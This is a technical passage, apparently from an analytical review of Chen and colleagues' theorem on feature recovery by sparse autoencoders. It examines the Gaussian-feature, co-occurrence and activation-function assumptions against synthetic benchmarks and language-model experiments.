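The same argument applies at every later step, with a longer list of used directions. Chen and colleagues set the target feature v aside from V at the start and track the neuron's alignment with it separately. Pre-activations on data points that contain v do not follow N(b, 1). Once the neuron points along v, the pre-activations on these points average 5.77 − 2.33 = 3.44, and nearly all of the points activate the neuron. In this example, the neuron's overall activation frequency rises from 1% to about 1.8%. The normal formula for p remains accurate after learning only if p is much larger than the feature's frequency.

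### Why it works for only a few steps

Each step uses up one more direction in the d-dimensional activation space and one more in the n-dimensional space of features. With n = 384 and d = 100, the first step uses 483 of the 38,400 numbers that define V. After 100 steps, there may be no unused directions left in the activation space. The argument therefore requires that the number of steps be much smaller than both d and n.

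The correction can also grow. Chen and colleagues bound its size by roughly √d times the length of the part of the weight vector that lies outside the plane containing w₀ and the target feature. So the approximation is good as long as the neuron has not drifted far towards other features.

The theorem can meet these limits because its steps are very large. Suppose the learning rate is so high that each step replaces the weight vector with the gradient's direction. The best-aligned of about a thousand random neurons starts with a cosine similarity of 0.32 to its feature. If the rest of the data behaves exactly like Gaussian noise, the similarity rises to about 0.66 after one step, 0.98 after two and more than 0.99 after three.

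Progress is this fast because the background noise, on average, pulls the neuron only along its current direction, w. When noise is spread evenly in all directions, the average of φ(w·x + b)x points along w, and so does the average of the full gradient. Only the target feature consistently pulls the neuron to the side. In the proof, the background weakens relative to this pull as d grows, which is why the theorem requires p to be smaller than roughly d/n.

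Ordinary training takes many more steps. Chen and colleagues used about 100 million tokens, batches of 8,192 and eight passes through the data for their runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where d is 1,536. That comes to about 98,000 steps, or 64 times d. Even ignoring the other differences from the theorem, Gaussian conditioning could run out of fresh directions within the first 2% of training. The pre-activations might well stay close to normal after that, since successive small steps are similar, but this proof does not show that they do.

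The technique also depends on the small output scale. At an ordinary output scale, a neuron's gradient includes the reconstruction f(x), which depends on Vw for every neuron. In 100 dimensions, 1,024 random weight vectors span the whole space, so the first gradient would already depend on all of V. Conditioning on all these products Vw would leave no randomness in V. A proof about interacting neurons would need another way to summarise their effect.

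### How much the robustness tests establish

In an appendix to the 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues give two reasons to think that the theory does not depend on the exact distribution of features. First, they drew features uniformly from the unit sphere in their synthetic experiments and still found the predicted relation between activation frequency and recovery. Second, Group Bias Adaptation works on real language models, whose features are not Gaussian.

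The synthetic experiments hardly depart from the assumption. Their features are Gaussian vectors divided by their lengths, so they are distributed uniformly on the unit sphere, and Chen and colleagues call them "Spherical Gaussian". Their directions have the same distribution as in the theorem, and only their lengths differ. In 100 dimensions, the length of a Gaussian vector varies by only about 7%. Equivalently, we could keep the original Gaussian vectors and let the coefficients vary by about 7% instead of being equal. The experiments test other simplifications, but they do not include clustered or otherwise structured features.

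Chen and colleagues argue that the sphere is more realistic because layer normalisation often normalises the features of language models. But layer normalisation rescales an entire activation vector. It doesn't give the individual feature directions equal lengths or spread them evenly over the sphere.

The language-model experiments use realistic features, but nobody knows what those features are, so the experiments can only measure recovery indirectly. Chen and colleagues trained an SAE with about 66,000 neurons on activations from the middle of Gemma2-2B and compared it with six other SAEs on SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. The table shows the score for Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) and the best competing score on each metric.

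| Metric | GBA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (higher is better) | 0.902 | 0.871 (Gated) |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0041 | 0.0158 (Matryoshka) |
| Share of neurons that ever activate | 0.970 | 0.918 (Gated) |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.779 | 0.778 (Gated) |
| RAVEL cause | 0.694 | 0.749 (Gated) |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.737 | 0.764 (Gated) |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.296 | 0.332 (TopK) |
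| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.184 | 0.312 (Matryoshka) |
| Sparse probing | 0.956 | 0.959 (Gated) |

GBA leads on four of the nine metrics. It reconstructs well, wastes few neurons and has by far the lowest absorption score. It does worse on tests that change a model's behaviour through individual neurons. For example, it ranks sixth of seven on the RAVEL cause score, which measures whether an intervention changes the intended attribute of an entity.

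These results support GBA as a practical method, but they are poor evidence about the theorem. GBA differs from the training rule in the theorem, so its performance could have causes that the theorem does not describe. In addition, most of the metrics measure usefulness, and an SAE can be useful without recovering all the true features.

Agreement between runs is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs from six random starts and counted the neurons that matched a neuron in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. These made up 0.37% of all neurons for GBA and 0.32% for TopK. The difference is consistent across pairs of runs, but both shares are tiny. Among the 10% of neurons with the largest maximum activations, the shares were 3.66% and 3.17%. A tenth of 3.66% is about 0.37%, so almost all the reproducible neurons are in this top tenth. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more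 consistent than either method on most criteria, although GBA was more consistent than they were among the few dozen neurons with the largest activations.

We can use these figures to roughly check the theorem's conclusion. Suppose two runs both recover every feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.975. The two neurons that represent a given feature are then at most 26 degrees apart, so their similarity is at least about 0.9. Each run should therefore contain at least n neurons with a counterpart in the other, but only about 240 of the 66,000 have one. If the activations are in superposition, n must exceed 1,536, so the two runs cannot both have recovered every feature this precisely.

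We cannot tell from the low agreement which assumption fails. Real features may have the wrong geometry, occur too rarely or require longer training. Still, these experiments are hard to cite as confirmation that the recovery guarantee holds outside the Gaussian model.

### What real feature geometry could change

Random features in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Among 384 Gaussian features in 100 dimensions, the most similar pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.4, and in higher dimensions the overlaps are smaller. A language model might instead represent related concepts with similar directions. Chen and colleagues do not analyze this case, but we can work out simple examples using the decoupled objective J from the previous section.

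A ReLU neuron that points exactly along one feature can turn towards a second, equally common feature that never occurs with the first, if the two are similar enough. With b = −2.33 as before, a data point that contains the second feature has a projection of 5.77 times the similarity between the two features. If the similarity exceeds 0.40, this projection alone clears the threshold, and the neuron begins to turn towards the second feature. For a similarity of 0.5, successive large steps reduce the neuron's similarity to its original feature from 1 to about 0.97, 0.92 and 0.89. The neuron settles midway between the two features, with a similarity of 0.87 to each, and matches neither closely. In 1,536 dimensions, the same calculation gives a similarity limit of only 0.10.

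The decoupled objective can favour a direction shared by a larger group of features over the features themselves, even when every pair is nearly perpendicular. Suppose half the features in the 100-dimensional example lean slightly towards some direction c and the other half lean slightly away from it, so that the similarity is 0.1 within each half and −0.1 across them. Overlaps of this size are typical of random features in 100 dimensions. But one data point in eight contains three features from the first half, and their small components along c add up to a projection of about 5.5. A neuron pointing along c therefore scores about 2.2 on J, roughly ten times as much as one pointing along a single feature.

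Other concepts may not correspond to single directions. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. If we describe a circle with 12 evenly spaced features, neighbouring features have a similarity of 0.87, so they are far from perpendicular. If the data covers the circle evenly, J is the same for every direction in the plane, so a decoupled neuron can stop anywhere on the circle. Different random starts would then produce different neurons for the same concept, and neither set would be wrong. When neurons interact, adding more of them can keep improving the reconstruction of the circle, so a large SAE might use many neurons on one curve or surface and leave fewer for other features. It is still unclear how often this happens in language models.

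A concept may also be impossible to isolate with a single threshold. Suppose a model represents temperature along a line, with cold at one end, hot at the other and lukewarm in the middle. A ReLU neuron is active on everything to one side of a boundary, so it can detect "hot" or "at least lukewarm", but not "lukewarm" alone. This problem does not arise in the model X = HV, because each concept adds a positive multiple of its own direction. The definition of feature recovery requires a neuron to match a concept's vector v_i, and "lukewarm" has no such vector.

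Researchers had reported that related categories form regular geometric shapes in a language model's representation space, but Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that completely random concepts form the same shapes. In high dimensions, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so they resemble the corners of a regular figure. Regular shapes alone are therefore not evidence against a random model such as a Gaussian V, though the result does not show that real features are random.

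### Would incoherence be enough?

Incoherence means that any two feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Chen and colleagues list it as a separate condition on the data, and a Gaussian V satisfies it. For a theorem about language models, incoherence would be a much better assumption than Gaussian features, because it describes a fixed set of features and doesn't require them to have been drawn at random. Chen and colleagues say that an extension to non-Gaussian features is non-trivial and outside the scope of their paper.

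Part of the proof would probably still hold without Gaussian features. The starting weights are random whatever V is, so each feature still has some neuron that starts out well aligned with it by chance. Incoherence limits how much this neuron initially overlaps with any other feature. It also keeps the lengths of the data points nearly equal, so the initial pre-activations of a typical data point are still close to N(b, 1).

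However, Chen and colleagues' definition of incoherence is too weak to prevent a neuron from merging two features. It requires the similarity between any two features to approach zero as the problem grows, but not at any particular rate. In the two-feature calculation, the largest similarity at which a neuron keeps the features separate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If the actual similarities shrink more slowly, a neuron will eventually merge the features even though they meet the definition. The number of steps this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the similarity. A theorem that guarantees recovery after a fixed number of steps could therefore be true even if longer training undid that recovery.

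The example of the two halves shows that a proof must also control the combined effect of many small overlaps. One way is to limit the length of Vc for every unit vector c. This length measures how strongly the features as a whole align with c. For a Gaussian V with n = 384 and d = 100, it is at most about √n + √d, or 30, but in the example it reaches 62. A bound close to the Gaussian value would exclude such groups of features, although it might also exclude the features of real language models.

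The hardest part would be replacing Gaussian conditioning after the first step. With V fixed, only the starting weights and the coefficients are random. Drawing new data for each step would make the coefficients independent of the current weight vector w, but w would still depend on V. A proof would have to show directly that the background activates the neuron at close to the expected rate and does not pull it consistently to one side. It might have to show this for only two or three updates with the theorem's large steps, but the small steps of ordinary training would require a bound that holds along the entire path.

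## What is assumed about how often features occur and which occur together?

The Gaussian assumption concerns only the directions of the features. Chen and colleagues also place several conditions on the coefficient matrix H. Together, these require that each data point contain a few clearly present features, that features occur with similar frequency, and that any two features rarely occur together. Language probably breaks most of these conditions. In experiments, some violations do little harm, but no method has yet fully recovered features nested inside one another.

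### The conditions on H

All coefficients are non-negative, and the squared coefficients of each data point sum to one. The table lists the remaining conditions, the first three of which are labeled H1 to H3 in the paper.

| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (H1) | No data point contains more than s features, and s stays fixed as n grows | Data points that contain more features as the total number of features grows |
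| Non-degeneracy (H2) | Where a feature is present, its average coefficient stays above a fixed constant | Concepts that are almost always faint |
| Low co-occurrence (H3) | Of the data points that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is well below 1/√n | Nested concepts and fixed phrases |
| Feature balance | The most common feature is more frequent than the rarest by at most some power of log n | Long-tailed frequencies |

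The simulations mostly use s = 3. When Chen and colleagues trained an SAE on Gemma2-2B, about 309 neurons were active on a typical token. The number of active neurons is only a rough guide to the number of features, but the gap between 3 and 309 is large. Technically, s = 300 also satisfies H1, because 300 is a constant, but the number of neurons required becomes a problem when s is large.

### Strong features need fewer neurons

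The width condition depends on how strong a feature is, which Chen and colleagues measure by its cut-off level h_i. This is the largest h, up to one, such that a large enough fraction of the data points containing v_i have a coefficient of at least h. That fraction must be at least one divided by some fixed power of log n. For n = 384, this threshold would be about 17% for the first power and 3% for the second.

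If every data point contains s equally strong features, each coefficient is 1/√s, so 1/h_i² = s and the width the theorem requires grows exponentially in s. Increasing s from 3 to 12 halves the coefficients, so a neuron's initial alignment must be twice as large, which raises the required number of neurons per feature to the fourth power. For p = 0.01, the estimate increases from 10⁶ neurons per feature to 10²⁴.

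This growth does not apply to a feature that is only sometimes strong. Suppose its coefficient is 0.2 on 95% of the data points that contain it and 0.8 on the other 5%. If 5% is a sufficient fraction, h_i is 0.8 and the same estimate gives about 1,300 neurons per feature, compared with 10⁵⁰ if the coefficient were always 0.2. The strong data points can be enough because they are the ones that activate the neuron and so supply most of its gradient.

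The theorem also requires h_i² to be much larger than log log n / log n. For n = 384 this ratio is 0.30, while h_i² is 0.33 when s = 3, so the simulations hardly meet the condition. For a million features the ratio is 0.19, so s would have to be well below five if the features were equally strong. These figures are only indicative because the theorem leaves constants unspecified.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of feature strength by making half the features stronger than the rest, with s = 7 and 512 neurons. Training recovered the strong features more reliably. Using several groups of neurons gave no clear advantage, which makes sense because the groups differ in how often their neurons activate, not in how strong a feature they require.

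Chen and colleagues recovered all 128 features in 42 dimensions using data in which half the points contained 3 features and half contained 20, so each feature occurred in about 9% of the points. They compared Group Bias Adaptation (GBA) with TopK, and counted a feature as recovered if some neuron's cosine similarity to it reached a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

| Method | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.8 |
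|---|---|---|
| GBA, target frequencies from 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GBA, target frequencies from 0.1% to 1% | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| TopK, K = 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| TopK, K = 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |

The cut-off level h_i may explain why the dense data points did not prevent recovery. About 13% of the data points that contain a given feature have only 3 features, so the feature's coefficient in those points is about 0.58 instead of 0.22. If 13% is a large enough fraction, 1/h_i² is about 3, not 20.

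GBA failed when its target frequencies were too low, because a neuron that activates on at most 1% of the data misses at least eight out of nine data points that contain its feature. GBA therefore also depends on its settings, although a wide range of targets is an easy default. TopK did well when K matched the 20 features of the dense data points and much worse when K was larger. All three values of K were above the true average of 11.5 features per data point, so the experiment does not show what happens when K is too small.

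### Common and rare features

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common word occurs 1/k times as often as the most common one. If features followed the same law, the most common of n features would occur n times as often as the rarest. As n grows, this ratio eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n, so the features would violate the balance condition.

The proof needs the balance assumption to limit how far a neuron drifts. It measures drift as the length of the part of the weight vector outside the plane of the target feature and the starting weights, divided by the neuron's alignment with the target. The bound on this ratio can grow at each step by a factor proportional to how much rarer the target is than the most common feature. Ignoring constants, if the target is ten times rarer, the bound could be a thousand times larger after three steps. This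 is an upper bound, so real neurons may drift much less.

Chen and colleagues tested unequal feature frequencies with 384 features in 100 dimensions, 1,024 neurons and s = 3. They made half the features rarer than the other half while keeping the average frequency fixed. With one group of neurons and p = 0.01, recovery dropped sharply once the rare features occurred less than about 0.3 times as often as the common ones. At that ratio, each rare feature occurs in roughly 0.36% of the data and each common one in roughly 1.2%. With several groups, training still recovered a good share of the rare features even at a ratio below 0.1.

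A ratio of 0.3 is mild compared with language, and milder even than the 1/log n = 0.17 that the theorem would allow if the power of log n were one. The likely reason is width, since the simulated network has fewer than three neurons per feature. A neuron that starts out equally aligned with a common and a rare feature receives three times as many data points from the common one. In the theorem's very wide network, each rare feature still has some neurons that start out clearly more aligned with it than with other features. The simulated network may have too few neurons for this.

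Ordinary gradient descent also learns a feature's direction more slowly when the feature rarely activates, as *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper proves that rescaling each update according to how much it changes the model's predicted distribution removes this effect near a solution. Its method has no encoder and finds each code iteratively, so the remedy does not transfer directly to a standard SAE.

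This slowness does not arise in the recovery theorem, because training takes very large steps and then rescales the weights to length one, which discards the gradient's size. Background noise can still outweigh a rare feature's signal, but the feature's updates do not need longer to add up.

### How often two features may occur together

Of the data points that contain feature i, a share c_ij also contain feature j. H3 requires the largest such share over all pairs, ρ₂, to be well below 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million features. Every data point that contains "poodle" also contains "dog", so the share for this pair is one, which violates H3.

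H3 also prevents any single feature from being very common. If every data point contains exactly s features, a counting argument shows that no feature can occur in more than ρ₂s/(s − 1) of the data. With s = 3 and a million features, this limit is at most 0.15%. A feature for "English text" would violate H3 even if it were unrelated to every other feature.

A rough calculation, which is not from Chen and colleagues, suggests where 1/√n could come from. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the data points that contain v_i. Its gradient then points roughly along their average, which for equal coefficients is proportional to

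v_i + Σ c_ij v_j, with the sum running over all j other than i.

If the features are equally long and nearly perpendicular, the unwanted sum is about √(Σ c_ij²) times as long as v_i. If we know only that no share c_ij exceeds ρ₂, the best bound on this ratio is about ρ₂√n, which is small only when ρ₂ is well below 1/√n.

This bound is loose for sparse data. If each data point has s features, the shares c_ij sum to s − 1, so the unwanted part is at most √((s − 1)ρ₂) times as long as v_i. This factor is small whenever ρ₂ is small, regardless of the total number of features. H3 may therefore be stricter than training requires.

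Chen and colleagues tested the condition with a single group of neurons, using n = 256, d = 48, M = 2,048, s = 3 and p = 0.01. Recovery fell sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√n, which is 0.0625 here. They call 1/√n the critical threshold for learning as well as for identifying the features.

The experiment used n = 256 throughout, so it cannot distinguish a limit that shrinks like 1/√n from a fixed limit near 0.06. The sparse version of the bound is also consistent with the drop. At ρ₂ = 0.0625 it allows an unwanted part 0.35 times as long as v_i, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.94, just below the 0.946 threshold for counting a feature as recovered. But this tilt probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would leave most neurons bunched just below the threshold, and Chen and colleagues found no clear peak in the similarities at ρ₂ = 1/√n.

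The data with 3 or 20 features per data point also breaks the condition. Any two features have a co-occurrence share of about 0.13, above the condition's upper limit of 1/√128 = 0.088, yet GBA recovered every feature. Low co-occurrence is therefore not necessary for recovery in general. However, every pair in this data occurs together equally often, so no feature consistently appears with one particular other feature.

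### Nested features, absorption and hedging

When one feature always occurs with another, it can be unclear which features should be recovered. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the only data points are a + b and a − b. Two neurons along these vectors reconstruct the data perfectly, so a single reconstruction loss gives no reason to isolate a. The data could equally come from two features that never occur together. Chen and colleagues accept that GBA may fail to separate hierarchical features, and note that their simplified theorem excludes such features by choosing the features in each data point at random.

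Even when it is clear which features an SAE should learn, training may favor others. In feature absorption, a neuron for a specific concept takes over part of the role of a neuron for a general one. Chanin and co-authors named this effect in 2024 and studied it using features for the first letter of a word. In the poodle example, let d and q be perpendicular unit vectors for "dog" and "poodle", so that a poodle is d + q and any other dog is d.

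The intended SAE has one neuron for d and one for q, so both are active on a poodle. Alternatively, the second neuron can output d + q on poodles while the first is inactive. This reconstructs the input equally well with fewer active neurons, so a sparsity penalty favours it. For example, an L1 penalty on a poodle falls from 2 to 1.41. The first neuron then appears to detect dogs in general, but it does not activate on poodles.

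To do this, the dog neuron must detect a direction such as d − q but output d. A neuron with tied weights cannot, because it detects and outputs the same direction. This may be one reason for GBA's low absorption score on Gemma2-2B. To check that the score was not an artefact, Chen and colleagues used individual neurons to predict the first letter of a token. They got F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 0.6 to 0.7, and cite scores below 0.5 for standard SAEs.

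Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has too few neurons, so one neuron represents a mixture of correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (2025), also by Chanin and co-authors, considers an SAE with one neuron and two features, where the second occurs only with the first. The loss has one minimum, between the first feature and the sum of the two.

In the dog example, suppose the neuron has a bias of zero and a weight vector of length one. The best direction is then 13 degrees away from d if one dog in five is a poodle, and 32 degrees away if half of them are. *Feature Hedging* suggests that reconstructing several features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. In its experiments with correlated features, SAEs with enough neurons for every feature learned the true directions.

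The recovery theorem excludes both absorption and hedging, because nested features violate H3. It also assumes far more neurons than features, which rules out the shortage of neurons that causes hedging. Absorption also depends on interaction between neurons. The dog neuron can stay inactive on poodles without harming the reconstruction only because another neuron reconstructs them. In the small-scale limit, that other neuron would not affect the dog neuron.

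Hedging can occur without interaction between neurons, because with one neuron, a bias of zero and weights of length one, the direction with the lowest reconstruction loss also maximises the decoupled objective J. Interaction can correct the hedging. In an ordinary SAE, a second neuron that learns "poodle" lets the first return to "dog", whereas a decoupled neuron keeps leaning towards "poodle" however many others there are.

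### Current methods on nested and correlated features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) breaks most of the conditions on H but keeps the feature directions close to random. It generates data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where a feature can occur only if its parent does and siblings never occur together. The features also have random correlations, and their base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. A data point contains 34 features on average. Because a child never occurs without its parent, ρ₂ is one, far above the limit of 0.008.

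They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 neurons, on 200 million data points. None performed perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on how closely neurons matched true features and on how reliably a neuron's activity indicated that its feature was present. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the data using only its first few neurons, then again using progressively more, so the early neurons tend to learn general concepts. Chen and colleagues suggest training this way to isolate a in their example.

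However, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the data relatively poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose neurons one at a time and subtract each one's contribution, improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

The ranking of methods is not settled. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on the same benchmark and found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. With 100 active neurons, the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. With 20, they were 0.64 and 0.31. These results are not directly comparable with the other paper's because *Sanity Checks* used a different measure of recovery and its own training settings.

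Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions by construction, so they argue that an SAE that fails on it is very unlikely to work on a real language model. Their argument holds only if the synthetic hierarchy and correlations are no harder than the real ones, which is difficult to check while the real features are unknown. The recommended SAE has only a quarter as many neurons as there are features. They chose this width because they expect SAEs for language models to be too narrow as well, but a poor result could therefore come from the shortage of neurons, the correlations or both.

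The encoder may also be part of the problem. Vafaii and colleagues study a model with binary features and Gaussian noise. They prove that when features overlap, a neuron that receives only one projection of the input cannot always compute the correct probability that its feature is present. Evidence for one feature can make the other less likely, and a single projection does not carry enough information to account for this. But they cite experiments by Barin-Pacela and others (2026) in which replacing a trained SAE's encoder with iterative inference did not close the gap in feature recovery, and the main problem was the dictionary the SAE had learned.

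## Why replace ReLU with a smooth function, and does it matter?

Chen and colleagues prove the recovery theorem for neurons with a smooth activation function, which bends gradually where ReLU has a sharp corner. This substitution probably matters less than the theorem's other simplifying assumptions, because the smooth function can approximate ReLU very closely and extending the proof to ReLU looks feasible. The smooth function differs more from JumpReLU and TopK, whose outputs are discontinuous.

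### The jump in the update

In the small-scale limit, the update to a neuron is a weighted sum of data points. Writing z = w·x for the projection, the weight of a data point is

q(z) = φ(z + b) + z φ'(z + b).

For ReLU, q(z) is zero below the threshold z = |b| and 2z − |b| above it, so at the threshold it jumps from 0 to |b|, which is 2.33 for p = 0.01. The first term of q is continuous there. The jump comes from the second term, which multiplies z by the slope φ', because φ' switches from 0 to 1 at z = |b|.

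The jump therefore comes from the corner and the bias together. With a bias of zero, q(z) is 2z for positive z and zero otherwise, so it has no jump. Sparser neurons need more negative biases and have larger jumps. For p = 0.001, the jump is 3.09.

This is a problem because the proof never determines the projections exactly. After the first step, z is a normal random number plus a correction, and Gaussian conditioning only bounds the size of that correction. If the random number is just below the threshold, a correction of one millionth can raise the data point's weight from 0 to 2.33.

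### Three conditions on the activation function

Chen and colleagues call an activation function "ReLU-like" if it meets three conditions. Here u = z + b is the pre-activation.

- **Smoothness.** The slope φ'(u) is at most one and changes at a rate of at most γ₁. The combination φ(u) + uφ'(u) changes at a rate of at most γ₂. Both limits may grow with the number of features n, but no faster than a fixed power of log n.
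- **Monotonicity.** The function never decreases, and for u ≥ 0 its slope stays above a positive constant C₀.
- **Fast-vanishing tail.** For every u below −κ₀, the sizes of φ(u), φ'(u) and uφ'(u) are at most n^(−c₀). Here κ₀ is at most of order 1/√(log n), and c₀ is a sufficiently large constant.

Monotonicity ensures that data points with large projections keep moving the neuron towards its feature. The tail condition keeps the many inactive data points from contributing noticeably to the update. ReLU satisfies every condition except smoothness.

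Smoothness limits how fast q can change. Substituting z = u − b gives

q = [φ(u) + uφ'(u)] − bφ'(u).

The bracket changes at a rate of at most γ₂ and the last term at a rate of at most |b|γ₁, so q is Lipschitz with constant L = γ₂ + |b|γ₁, meaning it changes at a rate of at most L. No finite L exists for ReLU with a negative bias.

### Softplus is not close enough to ReLU

Chen and colleagues give softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), as an example of a suitable function when they list the theorem's simplifications. It meets the first two conditions but appears to fail the third. For n = 65,536, 1/√(log n) is 0.30, and softplus at u = −0.3 is 0.55. The tail condition allows at most 0.000015 there, even with c₀ = 1. Changing the constant in κ₀ would not help as n grows, because κ₀ must shrink, while softplus falls to 1/n only near u = −log n, which moves away from zero. The shifted ELU, which they also show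 as a smooth ReLU-like function, has the same problem, since it equals eᵘ below zero and is therefore 0.74 at u = −0.3.

The detailed discussion of the definition also gives a sharpened softplus, log(1 + e^(γu))/γ, which does satisfy it. Its slope at −κ₀ is about e^(−γκ₀), so the tail condition requires γκ₀ to be at least c₀ log n. With κ₀ = 1/√(log n), γ must be of order (log n)^(3/2), or about 37 for n = 65,536, up to a constant factor. This is a fixed power of log n, as the smoothness condition requires. For γ = 37, γ₁ is about 9 and γ₂ about 2, so L is about 24 at b = −2.33.

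The table compares the weight q(z) under the three functions at this bias.

| Projection z | ReLU | Sharpened softplus, γ = 37 | Plain softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 2.23 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.70 |
| 2.32 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.84 |
| 2.34 | 2.35 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| 2.43 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.02 |
| 5.77 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 9.06 |

The sharpened softplus differs noticeably from ReLU only within about 0.1 of the threshold. Plain softplus gives substantial weight to data points well below the threshold, which would make features much harder to detect. In the example with n = 384, d = 100 and s = 3, a feature direction scores about 16 times as much as a random one on the decoupled objective J with ReLU. The ratio is almost the same with γ = 37, but it falls to about 2.3 with plain softplus because a random direction scores 0.12 instead of 0.01.

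A more negative bias would not solve this. The theorem allows biases down to about −√(2 log n), which is −4.71 for n = 65,536. At that bias, plain softplus still gives a random direction a score of about 0.014, compared with about 0.000001 for ReLU. The plain softplus example therefore looks like a mistake, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which applies to functions that meet the definition.

### How the smoothness bound controls errors

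With a ReLU-like function, an error of δ in a projection changes the data point's weight by at most Lδ. The resulting error in the next weight vector is at most proportional to L, and it affects the next projections. Chen and colleagues' bound on the neuron's drift can therefore grow at each step by a factor that includes L.

The theorem needs only a constant number of steps, so the total growth is still at most a fixed power of log n. Its other conditions make the initial error small enough that, when n is large, it stays small even after growing by such a factor.

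However, this guarantee is weak for realistic n. With L = 24, three steps multiply to a factor of nearly 14,000, before we include the other terms in the bound. This is a worst case, since it treats every data point as if it were at the steepest part of q, and most are far from it.

### Would the proof work for ReLU?

Chen and colleagues believe a more refined analysis could cover ReLU, and leave it to future work. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, supports this. If pre-activations are normal, the number of data points that a small error δ switches on or off is about |b|δ times the number that are active. At b = −2.33 the ratio is more exactly 2.67δ, or about 2.7% for an error of 0.01. The errors should therefore be harmless as long as δ is well below 1/|b|, which is about 0.4 here.

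Each switch changes a weight by about 2.33, so switches change the update by an average of about 6δ per active point. Points that stay active add another 2δ. The total of 8δ is smaller than the 24δ that the worst-case bound allows for the sharpened softplus. For large |b|, the average change is about b²δ, and the theorem keeps b² below about 2 log n. ReLU's average sensitivity therefore grows no faster than a power of log n, which is all the proof requires of L.

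The corner also matters less as training proceeds. As a neuron aligns with its feature, its average projection on the data points that contain the feature rises from about 1.9 to 5.77, which leaves far fewer of those points near the threshold of 2.33.

This is hard to turn into a proof because the data points are not independent. All projections come from the same n dot products between the neuron and the features. An error in one dot product shifts the projection of every data point that contains that feature, and many of these projections could be near the threshold at once. The errors and the positions of the data points also depend on the same matrix V, so we can't assume that the errors miss the points most sensitive to them.

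Chen and colleagues already handle a related problem when they bound how many data points activate a neuron. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tool, gives a bound based on the largest possible effect of every dot product on the count. For n = 65,536 and s = 3, this allows the activation frequency to fluctuate by about 1.2 percentage points, which is more than a target frequency of 1%. They instead use the Efron-Stein inequality, which bounds the combined variance from changing each dot product in turn. This bound is tighter because most neurons are inactive on most data, and it gives a fluctuation of about 0.15 percentage points, ignoring constants.

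This result bounds the number of points above a threshold only up to a constant factor. A proof for ReLU would need to show that few points lie in a narrow band around the threshold. Subtracting one such bound from another doesn't show this, because the error allowed by the constant factor could be larger than the difference.

The proof also measures many errors by sums of squares, which give jumps more weight than averages do. If a fraction 2.67δ of weights change by 2.33, the root-mean-square change is proportional to √δ, so making δ a hundred times smaller reduces it only tenfold. The error might still stay small over a constant number of such steps if it starts small enough, but the existing bounds would have to change.

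### Adding noise instead

Another way to deal with a discontinuity is to keep the activation function and add random noise. Kögler and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each weight update of their sign-based autoencoder, whose hidden units jump from −1 to 1. Noise of arbitrarily small variance is enough to keep the gradient well defined throughout training. Their experiments omit the noise and instead use a straight-through estimator, which supplies a substitute for the missing derivative.

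The same idea could apply to ReLU. In 100 dimensions, noise of about 0.006 in each coordinate of w shifts the projection of a typical data point by about 0.06. Averaging ReLU over shifts of this size gives a smooth function whose slope at u = −0.3 is below one in a million, small enough for the tail condition with n = 65,536 and c₀ = 1. Chen and colleagues include "noisy ReLU" among the functions that are smooth enough, and may mean this kind of average. However, if training draws the noise once per step, all data points share it. The update is then smooth only on average over many draws, and a proof would still have to show that a single draw is typical.

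### What a smooth function cannot represent

Chen and colleagues measure sparsity in their trained SAEs by counting non-zero activations, which works only if inactive neurons output exactly zero. Softplus is positive everywhere, even when sharpened, so this count would always equal the number of neurons M. The theory instead uses the number of positive pre-activations. This is reasonable for the sharpened function, whose output at u = −1 is about 10⁻¹⁸, but it makes sparsity depend on a chosen cutoff.

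With softplus, every neuron also receives some gradient, whereas a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every data point receives none, so gradient descent cannot revive it. Even a tiny gradient could change a softplus neuron's direction, because the theorem sets no upper limit on the learning rate and rescaling the weights to length one discards the size of the step. Dead neurons would not arise in the theorem's setting anyway, since with Gaussian features each neuron is active on roughly a fraction p of the data.

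### JumpReLU and surrogate gradients

The language-model experiments in the main part of Chen and colleagues' paper use JumpReLU, which does not meet their definition. In their version, a neuron's output jumps from 0 to |b| at the threshold, where the true derivative is infinite, so training uses pseudo-derivatives, also called surrogate gradients.

For the bias, their surrogate spreads the jump over a window of width ε around the threshold. The derivative has size |b|/ε inside the window and is zero outside it. Chen and colleagues note in the 2025 version of their paper that JumpReLU training requires tuning the width of such a window. A narrow window contains few data points, only about two in a batch of 8,192 if pre-activations are normal, b = −2.33 and ε = 0.01. A wide window contains more, but a small change in bias would not switch some of them on or off. Group Bias Adaptation (GBA)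 avoids choosing a width because it uses no gradient for the biases.

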